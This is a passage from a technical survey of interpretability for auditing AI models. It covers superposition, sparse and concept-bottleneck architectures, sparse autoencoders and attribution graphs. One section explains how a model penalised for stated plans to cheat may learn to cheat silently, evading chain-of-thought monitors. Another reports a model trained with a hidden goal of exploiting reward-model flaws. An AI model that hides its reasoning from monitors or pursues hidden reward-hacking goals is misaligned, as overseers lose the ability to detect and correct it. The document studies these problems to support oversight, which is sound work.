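The advice can still fail if the bank replaces its model before the applicant has paid off the debt, a problem that *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) addresses. Paying off the debt might also change other inputs, for instance by emptying the applicant's savings account. A bank that wants applicants to rely on a counterfactual would have to honour it for some period, or at least say how long it is likely to hold.

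### Which oversight tasks they can serve

| Task | Suitable evidence | Unsuitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Telling an applicant what would reverse a refusal | A counterfactual, confirmed on the current model | SHAP values |
| Stating the main reasons for a refusal | Exact SHAP values with a disclosed baseline | One run of SHAP on a small sample |
| Looking for faults in a model | Several methods, to suggest direct tests | Agreement between similar methods |
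| Checking whether a model uses a variable | Many runs that change only that variable | A SHAP value of zero |

A regulator can require proof in each case for the first task, since the bank only has to run the model once more. The second task depends on a policy choice about the baseline, which no technical test can settle. A validator looking for faults can tolerate some unfaithful explanations, because a false lead wastes only the time needed to test it. A court or regulator that treats the same explanation as proof, without testing it, can base a decision on an unfaithful explanation.

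None of the three methods can show how a neural network gets from its inputs to a score. Two networks that always give the same outputs would get the same Shapley values, even if they had learned different concepts. An auditor has to examine their activations and weights to tell them apart, for example with sparse autoencoders.

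## Whether frontier models can be built without superposition

Auditors need tools such as sparse autoencoders largely because ordinary training produces superposition. If developers could train a capable model whose features did not overlap, auditors could read much more of it directly. Researchers have built small language models with little superposition, but the designs that make most of a network readable are the hardest to scale.

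### Why training favours superposition

Suppose a network has one dimension in which to store two features. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The network could store one feature and ignore the other. If it always guesses zero for the ignored feature, its expected squared error is p/3, because the average square of a number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. (A better constant guess would barely help when p is small.)

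The network could instead store the features in opposite directions, by recording the first value minus the second. A positive number means the first feature is active, and a negative number means the second is. If only one is active, the network recovers its value exactly. If both are active, for example with values of 0.7 and 0.2, the network records 0.5. It reads the first feature as 0.5 and the second as 0, so it is wrong by 0.2 on each. When both are active, the error on each feature is the smaller of the two values, and the average square of the smaller value is 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected error is p² × 2 × 1/6, or p²/3.

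| p | Error if the network ignores one feature | Error if it stores both in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

When each feature is present with probability p = 0.01, ignoring one of two features adds a hundred times as much error as overlapping them. Training reduces error, so it favours overlap, especially for rarer features. Most of the things a language model needs to represent, such as a particular town or a rare programming error, are absent from nearly every sentence.

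The network can separate the two features only because it can replace negative numbers with zero. In a similar example with on-or-off features, Shi and colleagues calculate that a purely linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. They also describe three features stored in two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, an arrangement that also appeared in trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network can read back any one feature perfectly when it is active alone, but if all three are equally active they cancel out, which gives the same result as none being active.

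Large networks may have far more features than neurons. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 count of up to 34 million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It also cites theoretical work suggesting that a layer can compute with nearly as many features as the square of its width. A layer with 10,000 neurons might work with millions of features, but only 10,000 if each feature needed its own neuron. To avoid superposition, a developer has to make the layers much wider or accept a model that represents fewer features.

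In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced this kind of overlap in a small language model. They started with a model whose neurons were mostly easy to interpret and trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of its layers, which had 8,192. Each new neuron combined about 150 of the original ones. One new neuron responded to four unrelated patterns, including one about body parts and another about expressions of time.

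### More neurons with the same number of weights

Overlapping features interfere with one another, so superposition can reduce accuracy as well as interpretability. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network improves when the same number of nonzero weights is spread over more neurons. They trained an ordinary network, split each neuron into two or four, and gave each part a different share of the original neuron's inputs. They then removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights constant, and continued training.

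In one test, the network had to detect whether all four inputs were on in any of eight groups. With eight neurons, it was right 78.7% of the time. With 16 neurons and the same number of nonzero weights, it was right 99.4% of the time when the researchers kept each group's inputs together, and 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random. A random split still helps because two groups interfere fully only in a neuron that receives all eight of their inputs. By Kong and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of neurons makes this about 128 times rarer.

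Accuracy also rose on four image datasets. It sometimes doubled when the original network had very few neurons, but the gains shrank as the networks got wider. They shrank less when the number of image categories grew along with the network, which may be closer to a frontier model's situation. In one comparison on 100 categories, the split network matched a dense one that had 1.2 times as many nonzero weights.

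That is a modest saving, and Kong and colleagues did not test transformers, the networks behind current language models. They argue that fewer nonzero weights could save time because moving weights out of memory is often the bottleneck. But they accept that any real speedup depends on chips and software that handle sparse networks well.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

The most detailed attempt to train a readable language model comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and reduced the number of nonzero weights over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only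 about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They limited activations less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero.

With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string of text. For each task, a pruning algorithm looked for the smallest part of the network that could still reach a loss of 0.15, which is what a model would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 86%. The algorithm removed neurons and other small parts, called nodes, by freezing each one at its average activation. The remaining nodes and the connections between them formed the circuit.

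At equal loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well overall. Gao and colleagues mainly measure size by the number of connections, or edges, which gives sparse models some advantage because nearly every pair of neighbouring nodes in a dense network is connected. But the circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since performance collapsed when the researchers removed only the circuit.

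Making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but reduced its ability. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and increased its ability, which fits Kong and colleagues' results.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for double marks. The model handles this in two steps:

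1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from earlier words to later ones, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where a positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

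Anyone can follow this procedure, just as they can follow a points table. However, this task uses only nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes respond to one concept throughout the training data.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and chooses two brackets if the average is high. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment had the opposite effect, leading to too many closing brackets. Someone testing only ordinary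 code could easily have missed both errors.

The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks a variable's type.

### Whether the circuits match the model

A small circuit can do a task without showing how the full model does it. A replication from Anthropic's fellows program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense models did, this time measured by number of nodes, although the advantage was weaker on a task about question marks.

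The replication then tested the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had never learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes. Pruning can therefore build a behaviour out of parts that the model uses for something else.

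Some nodes also changed roles. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those cases right.

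These results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. The replication also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but ones with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also checked that their circuits are necessary. This check rules out circuits that the model does not use at all, but it does not show that each node does the same thing in the full model as in the circuit.

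*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies one weight at a time, without pruning. Its method is to set a weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, for example near verbs of speaking such as "shouted". The rule passes if it accounts for most of the weight's effect on new text while covering no more than half of that text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed.

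| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model with the same architecture | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. About six times as many weights passed the stricter test in the sparse model as in the other. The gap remained when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights whose removal had similar effects. But even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

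### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. If a dense model took three months to train, a sparse one would take at least 25 years on the same hardware.

Current chips are designed to multiply large, full blocks of numbers, which makes it hard to save computation by setting weights to zero. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, and only about 60 trillion by other means. The nonzero weights in a sparse network are scattered, so the chip either spends most of its operations on zeros or fetches the weights one by one. Training requires further computation because the algorithm has to keep calculating updates for the zero weights in case some of them should become nonzero. Many neurons also stop responding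 to any input.

Better software could recover part of this loss, and Gao and colleagues describe several ways to try. They don't expect to close the gap, even with special hardware, because a chip that can connect any weight to any input needs extra space for wiring. They conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the frontier. In a forum summary of the paper, its first author, posting as leogao (2025), sets a more limited goal of a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A later post from the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

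A year later, Barez and colleagues list the same two obstacles: the amount of computing required and the difficulty of keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More computing power alone would not remove the second.

### Bridges to dense models

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two at each layer with "bridges", which translate one model's activations into the other's. They trained the sparse model and the bridges so that a calculation could start in one model and finish in the other with little change in the prediction.

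They tested this on a sparse model and a dense model, each with four layers. In the sparse model, they found the node that records the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. They then translated the change into the dense model's activations, and the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit, which made a line of code look as if it should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

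Both edits worked as the sparse circuits predicted, so the two models represent something similar at those points. The dense model may still do the rest of the task differently. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another that imitates it applies here too, because a user cannot tell where the sparse model fails to match the dense one.

A bridged model that covered everything a frontier model does would be far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow range of important cases, such as deception or refusals to help. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents two ways forward: extracting sparse circuits from dense models and finding cheaper ways to train interpretable models.

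### Designs that limit activity

Several designs that need less compute leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons or features are active at once. Researchers at Anthropic introduced an early example, the softmax linear unit, in 2022. It replaces the usual step, which sets negative numbers to zero, with one that strengthens the most active neurons in a layer and weakens the rest. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that it increased the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text. But weakened neurons still pass on some information, and Korznikov and colleagues warn that the method can hide overlapping features instead of removing them.

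Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer lets only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer pass anything on. To measure how readable the neurons were, they had a language model describe what activated each neuron, then use the description to predict whether other passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons reached only 66.7%, so the limit on activity improved readability more than the extra width did.

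The circuits were also small. Given a story in which hungry Jack goes looking for something to do, the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability, and removing them cut the probability by about four fifths. The Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model to reach the same loss. It has only five layers and was trained on short children's stories, so its neurons represent simple things like loud noises and the moral at the end of a story. Nobody knows whether neurons for more abstract ideas would be as easy to describe.

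"Codebook Features" (2023) applies a similar limit to a separate dictionary, requiring the network to express its state at each layer as a few entries from a large "codebook". The paper reports that this worked on models of up to 410 million parameters, but that the wide codebook layers were inefficient.

Their own ParityTransformer reduces that burden by calculating each dictionary entry from its index number when needed, instead of storing it. They trained versions with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. To match a dense model's loss, the larger version needed 6.7 times as much text and took 1.22 times as long to process each token (a word or part of a word). Training therefore took about eight times as long, and about 14 times as long for the smaller version. However, the larger dense model had trained on only 3 billion tokens and would have improved with the 20 billion that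 the ParityTransformer used. A developer with a fixed amount of text would therefore lose a good deal of capability by choosing the ParityTransformer.

A ParityTransformer's neurons receive only the dictionary entries, so auditors can be sure that the neurons use these entries. On three well-studied tasks, changing the model's answer required editing fewer features than with sparse autoencoders on a dense model. But a language model's descriptions of the features were less accurate than its descriptions of the sparse autoencoders' features (0.796 compared with 0.859 and 0.891). A feature can be part of the computation and still be hard to put into words. The limit also does not apply to attention, where the researchers found it made interpretability worse.

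Another possibility is to use monosemantic experts. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. If each expert were monosemantic, meaning that it handled only one concept, a reader could see which concepts were involved. According to Korznikov and colleagues, ordinary mixtures are meant to save computation, and their active parts still respond to several concepts. Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with sparse weights, since both limit how much of a network is involved at once.

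### Concept-bottleneck language models

A concept-bottleneck model has to express its state as scores for named concepts before it gives an output. The largest such language model is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) says the model can trace each token it produces to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

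Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This suggests that the bottleneck reduces capability only slightly, but the other models also differ in their data and training methods. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, adds that concepts became easier to separate as models grew, across a thousandfold range of computing power. If this trend continues, interpretability need not worsen with scale, as it has so far for models with sparse weights.

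It is less clear how much of the model this makes readable. A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes it as a fairly ordinary network with a layer of concepts just before the output. If so, users can see which concepts led to a word but not how the rest of the network arrived at those concepts. Prototype networks for medical scans have the same limitation. The post also argues that training the concept scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts do not drive its decisions. Users can test this by suppressing a concept and checking whether the output changes as expected. They cannot directly check the links to training data because Guide Labs' public software does not include that function.

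| Design | Largest model | Cost | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Complete circuits for simple tasks |
| Sparse Transformer | Five layers | Eight times as many neurons | Most neurons, and short circuits between them |
| Codebook features | 410 million parameters | Wide, inefficient extra layers | The active codes at each layer |
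| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | About eight times the training computation | The features that enter each block of neurons |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Little lost capability, according to Guide Labs | The concepts behind each output |

The largest models in the table have the smallest readable share. Steerling-8B shows that developers can add a readable layer to a fairly large model with tolerable drawbacks, but it is not evidence that they could make the whole model readable.

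Ordinary models may also be less tangled than advocates of special designs assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons can describe a model's computation as compactly as features from sparse autoencoders. Only a few neurons matter for a given output, but each of them may still represent more than one concept. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, descriptions of ordinary neurons were only a little better than guessing.

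### Less superposition and more understanding

A network without superposition can still be hard to read. Shi and colleagues give an example with two neurons and two features that do not overlap. If the features' directions are at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, although no information is lost and the features do not interfere with each other. Someone reading the neurons one at a time would find them as confusing as if the features overlapped. Conversely, the ParityTransformer has more features than dimensions, so its features do overlap, but researchers know every direction in advance and can keep the overlap between any two small.

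Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, people would still have to understand how the neurons work together. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on a circuit with nine edges. At that rate, one person would need about 3,000 years for 10 million edges. Gao and colleagues therefore expect to rely on AI systems to interpret the circuits of more capable models, and someone would have to check those interpretations.

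Complex behaviour may also have no short description. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked leogao how the method could scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They also think a little superposition may always be useful to a network, in which case training would keep bringing it back. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even its small sparse models remain unexplained.

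An auditor may not need to understand the whole model. To find out whether it discriminates by age, for example, the auditor might only need to trace every path from age to the output. Sparse weights would make that easier because there would be fewer paths to check. But to rule out any hidden dangerous behaviour, the auditor would also have to account for the unexplained parts.

### Readable reasoning text

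Many frontier models already write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, known as a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. People or other AI systems can monitor this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI considers the text informative about concerning behaviour such as deception, and more immediately useful than the study of circuits. But OpenAI also calls relying entirely on the chain of thought a brittle strategy that may stop working over time.

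A model's written reasoning does not remove superposition, since a dense network still produces every word. It is also an incomplete record of the computation, so its faithfulness is in question, as it is for a post hoc explanation. But the model reads its earlier steps as it continues, and if a problem is too long to solve in one pass through the network, the model has to write down some of its working, where a monitor can see it.

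Whether this remains true depends on how developers train and build their models. If they penalize a model for writing that it plans to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing down its plan. The forum post raised the same concern about Steerling-8B's concept scores, that training a model to look right to a reader can break the link between what the reader sees and what the model does. Developers could also let a model pass activations instead of words from one step to the next, which might make it more efficient but would leave no text to monitor.

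A developer that wanted to keep a model's reasoning readable could train it without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning text, and require it to reason in words. The developer could also alter or delete a step to see whether the answer changes. If answers stop depending on the written steps after further training, monitors can no longer rely on the text.

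## Whether large networks can be decomposed after training

Written reasoning records only part of what a model computes, and frontier models are dense, so auditors who want to see the rest have to decompose the trained network. Researchers can now decompose a network's activations, the computation in its layers, or its weights. They have found real mechanisms in a commercial language model this way, but much of every large model remains unexplained.

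### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a layer's activations into a long list of numbers, one for each entry in a dictionary, and nearly all of them are zero. Each entry has a direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active entries to rebuild the activations:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the layer's activations, z is the list of entries and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training determines the values of E, b, D and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

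The two-neuron layer from the first section represents "dog" in the first neuron, "French" in the second, and "legal text" as 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The encoder can measure how well the activations match each direction, multiply the match by 5, subtract 4, and replace negative results with zero.

| Text | Activations | Match with "dog", "French" and "legal text" | Active entry |
|---|---|---|---|
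| About a dog | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.6 | "dog" = 1 |
| In French | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.8 | "French" = 1 |
| Legal | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | "legal text" = 1 |

The decoder recovers the activations exactly in all three cases, even though there are more features than neurons. This encoder would fail on a French legal text, but real layers have thousands of dimensions, so most pairs of features overlap much less.

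In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. The training algorithm looks for them by minimizing this loss over many texts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sum of the entries

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. The decoder could also rebuild the legal text from 0.6 of "dog" and 0.8 of "French", but those entries add up to 1.4 instead of 1, so the loss is lower with the single correct entry. The penalty also distorts the result slightly. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the "legal text" entry is 0.95, not 1. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

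After training, people or a language model read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and write a description of the entry. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so it is not a count of the network's features. The figure of 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet is the size of a dictionary, and Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of its entries were in use.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

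A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how later layers use it. A transcoder instead approximates a step of the computation, using a sparse dictionary to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input. Researchers can then calculate the direct effect of one dictionary entry on a later one by multiplying the first entry's activation by a fixed number derived from the weights.

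In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each entry reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. They used it to draw attribution graphs, each covering a single prompt. The nodes are the words of the prompt, the active entries and the possible next words, and the connections show how strongly each node contributes to others. Where the transcoder's prediction differs from the model's activations, they add an error node to make up the difference, so the corrected graph reproduces the model's output for that prompt exactly. A full graph can have millions of connections, so they remove the least influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

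*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, entries for Dallas activated entries for Texas, which combined with entries for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas entries and activated entries for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

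### Splitting the weights

Superposition also makes the connections between features hard to interpret. If two features overlap with others, the weights between them include some of the other features' connections. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them for each input.

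Shi and colleagues describe the largest test so far, on a language model with 67 million parameters. The method, VPD, produced 38,912 pieces, of which about 7,000 were in use. The number in use barely changed when the researchers allowed half as many pieces or four times as many, whereas with transcoders the number of entries in use grew with the dictionary. The pieces may therefore reflect the network's own structure more than the researchers' settings.

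VPD also labels some pieces as unimportant for a given input. Removing any combination of these should leave the output nearly unchanged, but an automated search found combinations whose removal changed it drastically. Somebody who read only the pieces labelled as important would therefore have missed others that affect the output.

### Results on production models

Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku used a dictionary of 30 million entries. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

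In one successful case, developers had trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, a reward model might favour answers that encourage people to vote. Lindsey and colleagues found that entries for these flaws were active whenever the model was talking with a user, whatever the topic. After listing some law schools, the model would abruptly change the subject. In 50 samples, it told the user to call the emergency services 42% of the time and to vote 56% of the time. Suppressing the entries reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

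An auditor would want this kind of evidence because it connects something inside the model to a behaviour. But the researchers already knew about the goal, so the experiment does not show that they would have found it in a model they knew nothing about.

Outside researchers can now use similar tools on models whose weights are public. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. The largest of these models has 27 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the model in the VPD test. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that researchers will use the Gemma Scope 2 tools to study safety problems that arise only in larger models.

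Shi and colleagues report that producing the first Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders, took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. To produce such a collection for a closed model, an outside auditor would also need the white-box access that Casper and colleagues recommend.

### What the dictionaries leave out

The 30-million-entry dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, even with an average of 235 entries active for each token. On a smaller, 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the smaller model's neurons with the transcoder, without correcting its errors, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original model answered wrongly or with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. In the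 smaller model's attribution graphs, 39% of the influence on the output passed through error nodes.

Larger dictionaries help, but slowly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an earlier model, Shi and colleagues cite a formula for the share of variance that a dictionary of n entries leaves unexplained:

0.186 + 2.708 × n^−0.317

The formula gives a share of 31% for a dictionary of about 16,000 entries and 22% for one of a million. If it holds for larger dictionaries, the share will never fall below 18.6%.

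The method can also fail completely on a single prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to the request because almost every node over the scrambled words was an error node. This failure is especially worrying for auditors because people who attack models often use strange prompts. The graphs also treat attention as fixed, which caused another failure. When the model picked the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph showed that it had copied the letter next to the right answer, but not how it recognized the year.

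Even a well-described entry may fail to activate when its concept is present. In Gemma 2 2B, an entry for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is larger when the S entry and a "short" entry both activate than when the "short" entry alone represents the word and its first letter. An overseer who relied on the broader entry to detect a concept would miss some cases and have no sign that anything was wrong.

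Dictionaries can also split up a concept that needs more than one direction. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show that the language model Mistral-7B arranges the months in a ring. A ring needs at least two dimensions, but each entry in an ordinary dictionary has only one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 entries that responded to names of months, and the 12 most important made up only 28% of the total activity. In their alternative design, an entry can cover several dimensions. Eight of these entries responded to the months, and two of them made up 67% of the activity, but the design reconstructed the model's activations less accurately.

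The results also vary between training runs. In a test that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers trained two dictionaries of 3,072 entries from different random starting points. For 94% of the entries in one, the other contained an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is a fairly loose match, since 1 means the same direction. In another study, the entries that reappeared across runs carried most of the useful information, while the unstable ones mainly responded to rare word forms. Dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's output differed more between runs. An auditor could guard against this by checking whether a finding also appears in a second dictionary.

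### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Researchers seldom know a network's true features, so they usually judge dictionaries by indirect measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these measures can be trusted. They first used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so a rarely active harmful feature could be especially hard to find.

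They then compared ordinary dictionaries for real language models with versions in which an important part was fixed at, or kept close to, random values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict when entries are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

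A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. The trained dictionaries may still have learned something, because the rest of each partly random autoencoder was also trained. One version only required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Training could change such a direction a good deal, since it could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature.

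The editing result is also less general than it looks. In the two other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, both kinds of dictionary scored about 0.5, so the test did not distinguish between them. Shi and colleagues mention a different test, based on how GPT-2 chooses which person's name completes a sentence, in which a dictionary with random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

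### Comparisons with simpler tools

An overseer who knows what to look for can use a probe, a simple model such as a logistic regression that predicts a named property from the network's activations. Probes need labelled examples, whereas sparse autoencoders do not. In one comparison on 500 concepts, probes and other simple supervised methods detected the concepts better than dictionary entries did. In another comparison, probes that used dictionary entries did worse on average than logistic regression on the raw activations, even when labels were scarce or unreliable.

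Dictionaries have also been disappointing for changing a model's behaviour. The 500-concept comparison scored attempts to make a model write about a given concept on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking the model in a prompt scored 0.894, while activating a dictionary entry scored 0.165. In a later study, choosing the entries more carefully gave results close to those of fine-tuning (further training on examples), but prompting was still better.

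Google DeepMind also had disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in 2025. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on such tools, even as it releases a large new collection of them. The main remaining advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. A researcher can then build a probe for a suspicious concept and test it properly.

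### Testing a decomposition by changing the model

Researchers test what an entry does by changing its value, often to zero, running the rest of the model, and measuring how the output changes. They need this test because a description of when an entry is active does not show its effect. They also make a change of similar size elsewhere for comparison, because any large enough disturbance may affect the output.

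*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) used the weights to predict which words a sparse autoencoder entry would make more or less likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the entries pointed to a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". Liu and Deng removed 100 such entries per layer from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the effect of removing each one with that of removing another entry of matching strength. Depending on the layer, the chosen entry had the larger effect on its predicted word in 88% to 100% of pairs. The typical change in the word's score was at least 0.8 for the chosen entries and at most 0.13 for the comparison entries. A change of 0.8 alters a word's odds by a factor of 2.2 if other words' scores stay the same. Each entry was tested on the prompt that activated it most strongly, so its effect on ordinary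 text may be smaller.

Testing a whole attribution graph is harder. Ameisen and colleagues removed entries one at a time and found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence their graphs predicted and the actual effect on other entries. They also made the same changes in the real model and in the graph's version of it. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged more with each further layer. Auditors therefore have more reason to trust a single step in a graph than a long chain of steps.

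Removing a part may have no effect even if the model uses it, because another path can do the same job, as with the two paths from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Strong changes can also push a network into a state it would not normally reach. Shi and colleagues describe attempts to erase concepts from image generators by suppressing dictionary entries. These attempts left visible flaws in 43% to 61% of images, compared with 1% to 2% for the unmodified generators. If a behaviour disappears after such a change, the reason may be that the change damaged the model.

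### Whether Rudin's objection carries over

Rudin objects that no explanation can match a black box completely. SHAP and LIME summarize how a network's outputs respond to its inputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits the network's own activations into active entries and an error term, which add up to those activations exactly. The objection applies more directly to a transcoder than to a sparse autoencoder, because a transcoder is a second model that imitates the original network.

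Attribution graphs improve on the explanations Rudin had in mind in one respect, because their error nodes give at least a partial warning of where a graph falls short. Anyone could see from the graph of the scrambled request that the method had failed.

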